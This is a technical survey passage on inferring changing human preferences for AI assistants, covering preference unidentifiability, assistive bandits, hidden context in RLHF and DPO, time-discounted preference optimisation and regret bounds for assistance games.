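Both theorems assume that the observer already knows which part of the model is the preference. Suppose Ana changes her preference with probability 0.1 each night and gestures correctly 80% of the time. Ben always wants coffee, but he goes through spells of mixing up the two pots. Each night there is a 10% chance that a spell begins or ends. During a spell he points at the kettle 80% of the time, and otherwise he points at the coffee pot 80% of the time. If Ben is equally likely to start inside or outside a spell, every possible record of gestures is as likely to come from him as from Ana. But the best assistant for Ben serves coffee every morning, while Ana needs one that follows her gestures.

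Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. One such planner produces π whatever the reward is.

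They assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so the difficulty does not come from small samples. Their framework also allows behaviour to depend on the whole history, so a person who stops ordering coffee in March may have a new preference, or the same preference and a planner that has worked differently since then.

One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't, by constructing three explanations that are about as simple as any explanation of π can be:

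- The person has no preferences and just behaves as described by π.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

If a planner and a reward explain someone's behaviour, reversing both gives an explanation that fits equally well and is almost exactly as simple. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to judge whether a person is pursuing their goals or consistently acting against them.

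Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the three above. This claim is less secure. They give good reasons to think that a full account of human biases would be long, but human behaviour is complicated too, and a realistic account of goals and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it. The point about reversal does not depend on this claim.

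They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, of the kind people make about each other all the time. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most readers would call this a bias rather than a brief change in how much someone likes chocolate, but the purchases alone don't establish that.

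With fairly modest assumptions, an observer can again infer a good deal. Assuming that people choose better than chance rules out the reversed explanation. Assuming that a slip on one morning does not make a slip on the next more likely rules out Ben. A designer who doubts this second assumption could use other evidence, such as whether the cup comes back empty, since Ana would drink her tea during a tea phase and Ben would leave his. This still assumes something about what people do with drinks they dislike, but that may be easier to defend than an assumption about gestures. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions will let an observer learn the rest from data, and they point to an early attempt that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. They also warn that an assistant with a wrong model of the person can confidently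 do great harm.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone who is learning what they enjoy will behave differently over time even if their underlying preference is fixed. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), a person faces several options, called arms after the levers on slot machines, and does not yet know how good each one is. Each round has three steps:

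1. The person requests an arm, based on the rewards they have seen so far.
2. The robot sees the request and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees the reward. The robot never does.

The person's preference θ, which here means the true reward distribution of each arm, never changes. Only their knowledge of it does.

If the person already knows which arm is best and, despite random slips, requests it most often, the robot can pull whichever arm has the most requests so far. On average, it will make only a finite number of mistakes, however long the task lasts. The same rule can fail badly when the person is still learning which arm is best. Suppose a user's first coffee happens to be bad, so they ask for tea. The robot serves tea, the user never tastes coffee again, and the robot treats every new request for tea as more evidence that tea is their favourite. Chan and colleagues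 prove that this can go on for ever.

They also prove that a different robot avoids the trap if the person most often requests whichever arm has given the best average reward so far. This robot tries every arm on a fixed timetable, at ever longer intervals, and otherwise pulls the most requested arm. The person gets to sample every arm, and the average loss per round goes to zero.

The people who learn best alone are not always the easiest to help. For example, a person who repeats a request after a good result and switches after a bad one never settles on the best arm, so alone they keep losing reward at a steady rate. But if every reward is either 0 or 1, a robot can infer the last reward exactly from each request and do as well as if it had seen the rewards itself. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this person and the robot together lost 3.5 units of reward compared with always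 choosing the best arm, while the best unassisted strategy lost 3.2. Across the simulated strategies, losses were lower when the person's early requests carried more information about the best arm (r = −0.82).

A robot can reduce a person's reward if it assumes they already know their preference when they are still learning it. One simulated person requested the arm with the best record so far 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise. A robot trained with the right model of this person added 2.13 units of reward over the 50 rounds, while one that assumed the person already knew the best arm reduced their reward by 3.95. In a separate test, an observer that made the same mistake had a worse estimate of the true rewards after watching five choices than before watching any.

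The right type of model can sometimes help even when its details are wrong. Chan and colleagues found that a robot trained on this 90% learner also helped the three other kinds of imperfect learner they tried, but the robots trained on those three all made the 90% learner worse off. The study used only simulated people, so it does not show which of these strategies resembles how people learn.

Learning can also make a preference easier to identify. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. One produces an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the results are swapped. If swaps happen half the time, both buttons are equally likely to produce either fruit. Someone who knows this presses them at random, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they like. Someone who is still learning tends to repeat a press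 that produced the fruit they like and to switch after one that didn't, so their choices reveal their preference.

Giles and Chan then built a task in which a fully informed person would behave identically under four different reward functions, so watching that person could not reveal which one was right. After watching 500 runs by a fairly reliable learner, the observer was almost certain of the right one. But in a small grid world, learners revealed less than informed people when both chose reliably (β = 10), and more when both chose rather randomly (β = 2).

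All of this depends on the observer knowing that the person is learning. The grid world had 25 possible rewards, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. After 181 runs, an observer that mistook a learner for an informed person, or an informed person for a learner, gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. Getting a parameter of the learning rule wrong mattered much less. For one kind of learner, observers using a wide range of wrong values still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. The errors were worst in the early runs, which supports the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording them.

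Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, infer the reward of a software agent while it is still learning. They group consecutive runs and treat the agent's behaviour as constant within each group, with the same compromise between noise and lag as a sliding window. The method assumes that the agent improves by gradient steps of a known, small size, which may not hold for people. Sivakumar and colleagues also note that an observer cannot always tell whether behaviour has stopped changing.

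The assistant should respond differently to learning and to drift. If a user's preference has drifted to tea, the assistant should serve tea, but if the user has only had one bad coffee, it may be better to offer another coffee.

### When the assistant helps produce the evidence

So far the drift has been independent of what the assistant does. If serving coffee can make someone want coffee, an assistant that acts on its beliefs about that person's preferences will find it hard to tell its own influence from spontaneous change.

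Suppose the assistant always serves whatever the user points at. Among users like Ana, whose preferences are unaffected by what they drink, 64% of those who get coffee today will point at the coffee pot tomorrow, compared with 36% of those who get tea. This difference arises because the assistant serves coffee mainly to people who already want it, and most of them still want it the next day, but it looks as if coffee creates a taste for coffee. Statisticians call this confounding, because the existing preference is a common cause of both the action and its apparent effect.

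Sometimes no statistical model can correct for this. Imagine a third user, Carla, whose gestures are right only 75% of the time and who is easily influenced. If she gets the drink she did not want, she comes to prefer it overnight with probability 0.276. If she gets the one she wanted, she switches to preferring the other with probability only 0.041. With these values (rounded to three decimals), Carla is exactly as likely as Ana to produce any given sequence of gestures, of any length. Carla makes more wrong gestures than Ana, but each one gets her the drink she did not want, which makes her more likely to want that drink the next day. An assistant that follows its users' gestures therefore cannot learn from them which woman it is influencing, however long it observes them.

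The trouble arises because this assistant never serves different drinks after the same gesture. Making some of its actions independent of its beliefs would fix this. If it sometimes chooses the drink by tossing a coin, Ana's next gesture will be towards coffee half the time, whichever drink she got. Carla's will be towards coffee 56% of the time after coffee and 44% after tea. With about 300 random servings, spread over many users of one type, this 12-point gap would be twice its sampling error.

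A random drink scores zero on average, while following Ana's gestures scores 0.6 a morning, so 300 random servings would lose about 180 points. Serving nothing also scores zero, and comparing those mornings with the others would reveal an effect that coffee and tea share. If any hot drink made users more likely to want a change, for example, comparing coffee with tea could miss it, because that comparison shows only how their effects differ.

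The assistive bandit contains something close to both ideas, although Chan and colleagues introduced them for other reasons. The robot that tries every arm on a timetable takes some actions that do not depend on the person's requests. In another version, the robot chooses each round whether to pull an arm or let the person pull one, and it learns about the person only when it lets them pull. This robot learned to pull the arms evenly at first so that the person could learn about them, then to let the person pull while it watched, and finally to pull the arm it judged best. When the robot assumed that the person already knew their preference, it skipped the first phase.

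A randomised trial can show that serving coffee changes later behaviour, but not what has changed inside the person. A user who asks for coffee more often after being served it may have acquired a new taste, discovered an old one, or formed a habit of looking at the coffee pot. Carroll and colleagues define θ broadly, so it would change both if the taste was new and if it was newly discovered.

Varying which of two drinks people try first might tell a newly formed taste from a newly discovered one. After tasting both drinks many times, people who were discovering a fixed preference should make the same choice whichever they started with. If what they drink shapes their tastes, the first drink could still affect their choice years later. But the assistant would have to give everyone plenty of both drinks, including people who keep asking for only one.

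## When preference data mix different people and times

A filter works only if the assistant's data show who took each action and in what order. Companies that train language models on human feedback pool judgements from many people, often over long periods, in one dataset, and usually leave out who made each judgement and in what order. Each entry holds a prompt, two possible replies and which reply somebody preferred. A model trained on such a dataset can represent a mixture of different preferences as a single set.

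### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is a neural network that gives each reply a a score r(a). To connect scores with answers, designers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann-rational human choosing between two options with β = 1:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

If two replies' scores differ by 2 points, people choose the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). A second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to give high-scoring replies while keeping it close to the original model. The two stages together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges them. It divides each reply's current probability by its probability before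 training, uses the logarithm of that ratio as the reply's score, and fits these scores directly to the comparisons.

The score depends only on the prompt and the reply, so the model has to treat anything else that influenced an answer as chance. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these other influences hidden context. Hidden context includes the person who answered, their criterion and their biases. It also includes the date if people's preferences vary over time and the model ignores when they answered. If a person's θ changed during data collection, the hidden context of each answer is the value of θ when they gave it.

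### Why the model can pick the wrong option

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, an option's average win rate against the others. In the voting rule of the same name, a candidate earns a point for each rival a voter ranks below them. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can assign any scores.

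The reason lies in how the fit works. Apart from a small penalty on extreme scores, the best-fitting scores satisfy

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

for every option a. The model may get individual pairs wrong, but it must reproduce each option's total win rate. The left side rises with r(a), so the option with the highest total gets the highest score.

Suppose one person has compared three styles of reply, A, B and C, without error. They now rank the styles A, B, C, and 55% of their answers come from this period. The other 45% come from an earlier period, when they ranked the styles B, C, A.

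| Style | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.225 |

The model picks B, although the person now wants A and most of the answers are recent. Its fitted scores put B about 0.53 above A, so it predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, but in the data B does so 45% of the time. More data of the same kind would not correct this. The model would rank A first only if more than two-thirds of the answers were current.

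A's defeat also depends on C, which the person has never ranked first. Without C in the dataset, A would beat B by 55 to 45. The person could even get A by lying. If they said in all their recent answers that they preferred C to B, the averages would be 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.50 for C.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO also ranks replies by Borda count, and that the ranking depends on which alternatives the designers happened to include and how often. They tested how much this matters on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using the responses to estimate how much different groups liked each option. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

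When the hidden context is who answered, a natural alternative is to rank options by their average value to everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking agrees with this average if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. The two can disagree when a minority cares much more than the majority. In their example, most students who use a college admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to favour replies that omit the grants, although they matter a great deal to the few who need them. No method can always recover the average from such comparisons, because each answer records which option a person preferred but not how strongly.

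If the hidden context is the date, recovering the average may not help. Suppose a person's first, second and third choices are worth 2, 1 and 0. Averaged over both periods, A is worth 1.10 and B 1.45, so an assistant that knew the exact averages would also pick B. An assistant meant to serve the person's current preference needs to separate the periods.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, distributional preference learning (DPL), at least detects that something is missing. It gives each reply a range of scores:

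1. For each reply, the network outputs a probability distribution over scores. One version outputs the mean m(a) and variance v(a) of a bell curve. The other outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.
2. To predict a comparison, the method imagines drawing one score for each reply and computes the chance that a's is higher, counting ties as half. For bell curves this is Φ( (m(a) − m(b)) / √(v(a) + v(b)) ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.
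3. Training makes the recorded answers as probable as possible, as before.
4. The designer compares the variation between replies with the variation within them. The measure r² is the variance of the mean scores, divided by that variance plus the average variance within a reply. A low r² suggests that hidden context has a large effect.

The spread represents disagreement in the answers, so it does not disappear as the dataset grows. With four possible scores from 0 to 3, DPL can fit the three styles exactly. B always scores 2 and C always scores 1, while A scores 3 with probability 0.55 and 0 with probability 0.45. These scores show that opinion on A is divided, but not that the division is between past and present. B still has a higher mean score than A, 2 against 1.65.

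The main experiment, from 2023, used a dataset in which half of the comparisons recorded which reply was more helpful and the other half recorded which was less harmful. The criterion used for each comparison was hidden from the model. The researchers then ran the reward models on pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful reply higher. The risk-averse versions used the 1st percentile of each reply's scores instead of the mean.

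| Reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL with bell curves, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL with fixed scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

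DPL detected the mixture. For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. The protection against jailbreaks came entirely from risk aversion, since both versions of DPL did worse than the standard model when they used the mean. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

Risk aversion makes sense when a reply should satisfy both criteria, but it handles a changed preference poorly. A, the person's current favourite, has a lowest score of 0, so a risk-averse model would rank it last, behind C.

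### A code for each user

If the dataset records which answers came from the same person, a model can learn what distinguishes that person from others. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a hidden vector of numbers z to the reward, which becomes r(a, z). Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), has two networks that learn together:

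1. An encoder reads several comparisons by one user and outputs a bell-shaped distribution q over z.
2. The method draws a z from q, and the reward model uses it to predict another comparison by the same user.
3. Training maximises E[ log σ(r(winner, z) − r(loser, z)) ] − KL(q ‖ p). The first term favours accurate predictions. The second is a penalty that grows as q moves away from a fixed starting distribution p.

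The encoder infers a new user's z from a few answers, without retraining. The distribution q is a belief about the user's preference. The encoder computes this belief roughly as Bayes' rule does in a filter, but it learned how to do so from other users.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users who cared only about helpfulness or only about honesty, using only pairs of replies on which the two types of user disagreed. With a small language model (GPT-2), VPL predicted 74.8% of the choices correctly, while a standard reward model and DPL were both close to 50%. With four types of user, VPL reached 61.5% and the standard model 53.5%.

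VPL did worse in later comparisons. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), which used different base models, it scored 50.2% on the two-type benchmark, no better than guessing. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports 58.3%, 67.3% and 67.0% for VPL in three domains. A reward model of similar size with no personalisation scored 66.6%, 67.0% and 71.9%. The best model in that benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain.

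Newer methods do better by starting from a strong general reward model. *EpiPersona* (2026) describes two of them. LoRe combines a small set of shared reward functions, weighted differently for each person. MRM uses meta-learning to find starting parameters that can be adapted to a new user from a few answers. In one comparison in *PerSPL* (2026), VPL scored about 57%, an unpersonalised reward model 64.5%, and MRM built on that same model 70.0%. Personalisation therefore added 5.5 percentage points to a general model that already outscored VPL.

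A mixture method sorts people into a few types instead. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) train one language model for each type with a method called EM-DPO, which alternates two steps. The first computes the probability that each person belongs to each type, based on how well that type's model explains all of their answers. The second retrains each type's model, weighting each person's answers by the probability that they belong to that type. The researchers tested EM-DPO on simulated respondents from four countries, who each answered 32 polling questions. It was more accurate than a single DPO model for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan, but slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico.

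All of these methods summarise a person by one code, one type or one set of weights, and none includes a transition P(θ' | θ). VPL's encoder samples a user's answers without regard to when the user gave them, so if half date from before a change, the resulting code may fit neither period. A designer could recompute the code from a sliding window of recent answers, but shortening the window makes the code noisier, while lengthening it delays the response to change. *P-GenRM* (2026) needs only three past choices to analyse a user's preferences, which would allow a short window. *EpiPersona* combines a person's history with the current episode, so its predictions can vary with the situation, but this does not model how a preference develops.

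The driver modes that Bıyık proposed are a latent variable that changes over time. While a driver is being competitive, a model of this kind can keep what it learned when the same driver was patient, and use it again later. The dataset must then record who gave each answer and in what order.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

Designers who know only the date of each comparison can still favour recent ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, allow the reward to depend on time and aim to learn its value at the present step T. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), multiplies the loss from a comparison made at step t by

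γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ is between 0 and 1. This is a forgetting factor applied to the training of a language model, and γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO.

In the example with three styles, A overtakes B only if the discount is strong enough that an old answer counts for less than about 61% of a new one. With γ = 0.95, this happens when the old answers are at least ten steps older than the new ones.

Son and colleagues assume a limit on the total amount of drift, but no particular pattern. For a simplified class of models, they prove that the method's shortfall in reward shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. Standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences are fixed. Under these guarantees, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as much data when preferences drift, compared with four times when they are fixed.

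The experiments used Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and simulated drift over 100 time steps. In one experiment, opinions on global issues moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO correctly predicted more than 60% of the final preferences, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. In other experiments, the preferences switched suddenly from those of one automatic judge to those of another. The advantage of NS-DPO reached 20 percentage points when the switch was recent and reversed most of the preferences. When nothing changed, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn the effect of time, made little difference.

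For one of the datasets, the researchers calculated γ from the true date of the switch, which a designer would not normally know. However, γ may not need to be chosen precisely. In a small synthetic test, any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 gave about the same final accuracy.

NS-DPO's discount applies to everyone equally, so it gives less weight to good evidence about people who have not changed. It also cannot distinguish people changing their minds from different people answering. Suppose a company recruits mostly students in its first year and mostly pensioners in its second. NS-DPO would then move the model towards the pensioners' preferences, even if no individual's preferences had changed.

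Later work applies the idea on other timescales or keeps the old preference available. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) builds decay over time into preference optimisation for conversations with many turns, and varies how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. *Engram Injection* (2026) trains a language model to give different answers for different dates. If a user's favourite colour changes from blue to green, the model should favour blue when the question concerns a time before the change and green when it concerns a time after it. The training target is the margin

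m = log P(new answer) − log P(old answer)

which should be negative before the change and positive after it. This requires someone to record what changed and when, whereas NS-DPO needs only the dates of the comparisons.

Most of these tests simulate the drift, but *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used real participants, who answered moral questions in several sessions. The researchers trained a model on each participant's answers from one session and measured its errors on later ones. If preferences really change, the errors should grow with the time between sessions. Many methods still assume that preferences stay the same. Fukuda and Inoue (2026) make this assumption in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, so the particle filter they use to estimate what survey respondents want has no step that moves the particles to represent drift.

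### What unlinked answers cannot reveal

If a dataset records neither names nor dates, much of the hidden context cannot be recovered. Suppose a café sells coffee in three strengths. Half its customers like strong coffee and half like weak coffee, and each step toward the strength they like is worth 2 points to them. The café asks each customer to choose between two of the strengths. Every comparison comes out 50–50 because the two groups cancel out. Customers with no preference would produce the same results. Chidambaram and colleagues use a pair of opposite preferences like this to prove that one two-way choice per person cannot reveal the mix of preferences, however many people answer.

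A single choice among three options can distinguish the divided customers from the indifferent ones, because the divided customers would pick medium coffee 12% of the time and the indifferent ones 33%. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 theorem from economics that one choice per person among three or more options is enough to determine the whole mix of preferences. The theorem assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features, that these features vary enough, and that the options people see do not depend on their preferences.

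In a simulation with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, switching to three-way choices raised EM-DPO's accuracy for the opposite pair from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly. Models given everyone's true type scored between 71% and 77%, so EM-DPO's predictions were still far from good despite the theoretical guarantee.

Even if we know the mix of preferences, we can't tell which answers belong together or which preference is current. In the example with styles A, B and C, the win rates would be the same if A, B, C were the old ranking and B, C, A the new one, but the best current choice would be B instead of A. No analysis of those comparisons could distinguish the two cases without a date or some other link.

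Linking even two answers from the same person helps explain disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider three reasons why anonymous answers might split evenly in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* Everyone may be choosing at random, people may hold firm but opposite views, or they may have no preference and answer only because the form requires it. A single forced choice per person cannot separate these cases. Asking the same person twice shows how much of the disagreement is lasting, and letting people decline to choose shows how many have no preference. If choices count as +1 and −1, the lasting part is the covariance between a person's two answers, the same quantity that separated drift from noise in the tea-and-coffee gestures ("Telling a changed preference from noise and error").

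The number of repeated comparisons a designer needs depends on the goal. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) want to rank language models by their average value to users. If Δ is the smallest difference in average value that matters, the number of repeats a simple method needs per user and task grows at least as fast as 1/Δ². Better methods need only about log(1/Δ), which is the best any method can do in the worst case. Real datasets rarely contain many repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that one collection from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

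Both analyses assume that a person's preference stays the same between repeats. If it changes, the results depend on how far apart the repeats are. For the tea drinkers with a switching rate of 0.1, two independent gestures would have a covariance of 0.36 on the same morning but only 0.039 ten days apart. A designer who used the later pair would conclude that nearly 90% of the lasting disagreement between users was noise. Repeats close together avoid this error, but people who see the same question twice in a minute may remember their first answer. To separate differences between people from changes within them, a company would need to ask the same people again after both short and long intervals, and record who answered and when.

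## How well any assistant can do when preferences move

Even an assistant with complete, dated records of one person will lose some reward while it catches up with a change. Learning theorists measure such losses as regret, the reward a benchmark strategy would have earned over T rounds minus the reward the learner earned. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but if it grows in proportion to T, the average stays steady however long the learner practises. The table shows what some common growth rates mean, ignoring constants.

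| Regret grows as | Average loss per round after 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| √T | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| T^(2/3) | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| T^(3/4) | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| T/6 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

### Benchmarks that may change

Regret is usually measured against the best single action in hindsight, which is too easy to match when preferences change. Suppose a user wants coffee for 100 mornings and then tea for 100, and the right drink scores +1 and the wrong one −1. Serving either drink every morning scores 0 in total, so an assistant that always serves coffee has zero regret.

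Tracking regret compares the assistant with a benchmark that may change its action a limited number of times. In this example, a benchmark allowed one change scores 200, and the assistant's regret is 200.

*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) credits Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth with the first study of a changing benchmark. Their Fixed Share algorithm gives each of K actions a weight and raises the weights of actions that have done well. It then makes every action share a small fraction α of its weight with the others, as *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) sets out:

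new weight of i = (1 − α) · w_i + α/(K − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} w_j

The sharing step in Fixed Share uses the same formula as the prediction step in Jain and Argall's filter, with actions in place of goals. Sharing keeps every weight high enough to recover quickly after a change. If the benchmark has p segments, with one action in each, the regret of Fixed Share over T rounds grows as √(Tp), apart from logarithmic factors, and this guarantee requires no model of how people change.

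### A repeated game of assistance

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* applies these ideas to a game of T rounds in which the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), only the human sees the current preference, and both players receive the same reward, here between 0 and 1. In each round, the assistant sees the human's action before choosing its own.

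Unlike the tea-and-coffee assistant, this one sees its reward. It does not see what its other responses would have earned, but the human can work that out because they know the preference.

The benchmark is a pair of fixed policies. One (π_H) assigns a human action to each preference, and the other (π_A) assigns a response to each human action, so together they amount to a code. Assistance regret is

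α · max_{π_H, π_A} Σ_t r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − (reward actually earned)

With α = 1, the players must match the best code. With a smaller α, they need only match that fraction of its reward.

Suppose a user wants tea, coffee or juice each morning but can only point at the kettle or the coffee pot. The assistant scores 1 for serving the drink the user currently wants and 0 for anything else. Over 100 mornings, the user wants tea 50 times, coffee 30 times and juice 20 times. The best code uses one gesture for tea and the other for coffee, and scores 80. The same code is best however often the user's wishes change, because the gestures convey the changes.

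### Why the guarantee stops at 63%

The three-drink game has only 2³ × 3² = 72 pairs of policies. With ten preferences, ten human actions and ten responses, there are 10^20. To make the search manageable, the researchers first imagine a coordinator who chooses both policies. Once the assistant's policy is fixed, the human's best reply is simply the action that leads to the highest reward, so the coordinator only has to choose the assistant's policy. This is a set S of pairs such as (kettle, tea), with one pair for each human action. Its value under preference θ is

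V_θ(S) = max over (a_H, a) in S of r(a_H, a; θ)

This function is submodular, which means the more pairs a set already contains, the less a new pair adds. Over the 100 mornings, (pot, coffee) adds 30 points to an empty set but nothing to a set that already includes (kettle, coffee).

Fast methods exist for approximately maximising submodular functions. The one used here lets the coordinator give each human action several responses with fractional weights, which turns the search into a smooth problem that standard methods can solve. The method then draws an actual policy at random according to these weights.

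The draw can lose value. Suppose there are k human actions, and each gives a fraction 1/k to the only response that suits θ. The fractions add up to 1, so this is a complete success in the smooth problem. But if the draws are independent, the chance that at least one picks the right response is 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, which is 75% for two actions and falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as k grows. The guarantee therefore has α = 1 − 1/e.

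No fast algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which is to find the k sets in a collection that together contain the most elements. Each element becomes a preference and each set becomes a response. A response earns 1 if its set contains the current preference. The human has k actions, so choosing a code means choosing k sets.

In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k sets cover everything from those in which no k sets cover much more than 63%. A fast learner with a better α, trained for long enough on random preferences, would often recognise the first kind and would never mistake the second kind for it. That would put an NP-hard problem in RP, the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with errors in one direction only. Whether RP equals NP is unknown. The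 obstacle matters only in large games. In the three-drink game, a learner could compare all 72 pairs.

### A stable human and an adaptive assistant

In the actual game there is no coordinator. Instead, the human runs the coordinator's algorithm privately and plays the human half of each code, while the assistant has to learn the other half from its rewards. The researchers prove that, apart from a small allowance for bad luck,

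assistance regret ≤ coordinator's regret + assistant's tracking regret

where the tracking benchmark may change whenever the coordinator changes the code. The human should therefore change codes rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly when it happens.

To keep the human stable, the researchers use an optimisation method that seldom changes its answer. They also reuse the same random numbers in every draw, so that the policy changes only when the fractions do. The number of changes, p, then grows roughly as √T. The assistant runs a separate copy of Fixed Share for each human action. Substituting p = √T into the regret rate √(Tp) gives regret that grows as T^(3/4).

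A shared code reduces this to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Before the first round, the two players agree on a random string of human actions and a way of spelling out any assistant policy. When the code changes, the human plays the string and then spells out the new policy, so the assistant doesn't have to find it by trial and error. The string is long enough that it appears by accident with probability at most 1/T. No pair of algorithms can guarantee slower growth than √T, but it is unknown whether a pair can reach √T without the shared code.

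These rates apply to the very long run. For a million mornings of the three-drink game, the formula in the proof allows about 34,000 changes of code, each of which takes 44 gestures to announce. The announcements would take about 1.5 million mornings, so the proof guarantees nothing useful over a million mornings, although the algorithm may do better in practice.

The human's role is a more serious limitation, as in CIRL. The assistant can use any learner with low enough tracking regret, but the human has to run a particular optimisation algorithm, so an assistant helping a real person may do worse.

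### When the number of changes sets the limit

None of these rates depends on how often the preference changes, because the human sees every change and can signal it. Without reliable signals, an assistant may be unable to avoid regular mistakes. The original tea-and-coffee user's preference switches overnight with probability 0.1, and their gestures are right 80% of the time. Suppose someone tells the assistant each evening what the user wanted that morning. Its best policy is to serve that drink the next day, which is more likely to be right even when the user gestures for the other one. The assistant is still wrong on 10% of mornings and loses 2 points each time, so it averages 0.2 points a morning less than an assistant that always knows the preference. No learning algorithm can remove this loss, so regret grows in proportion to T.

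Published bounds show the same dependence on the number of changes. Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018), in *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, study a learner in an MDP whose rewards and transitions change l times, at moments fixed in advance. The learner uses only its last W observations, and its regret is at most about

2lW + C · T/√W

where C depends mainly on the size of the MDP. The first term is the cost of lag after each change, and the second is the cost of noise, as with any sliding window. The best window is proportional to (T/l)^(2/3), which gives regret of order l^(1/3) · T^(2/3). With eight times as many changes, the best window is a quarter as long and the bound doubles.

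Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits*, model a user whose hidden state follows a Markov chain that recommendations do not affect. The system already knows, from other data, what users in each state like. In each round it draws a state at random from its current belief and makes the best recommendation for that state. Its regret over n rounds is at most of order

n^(2/3) · √(|S| · L · log n)

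where |S| is the number of states and L is the number of stretches without a change. If the state changes with probability at most p per round, L averages at most 1 + pn. For any fixed p above zero, the bound then grows faster than n and guarantees nothing. Hong and colleagues consider this acceptable because they expect changes to be rare.

Some methods that detect changes and start again have better guarantees, of order √(nKL) for K options. But in tests on artificial users built from film ratings, a similar method earned less over 2,000 rounds than systems that drew from a belief. Each user switched between the tastes of five real people about every 400 rounds. The systems that drew from a belief had an important advantage, because they began with a model of the five possible tastes.

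An assistant can also test options to find out which state the user is in. *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (2026) identifies three sources of regret for such a learner: recent history may fit more than one state, the learner gives up reward when it tests, and test results go out of date.

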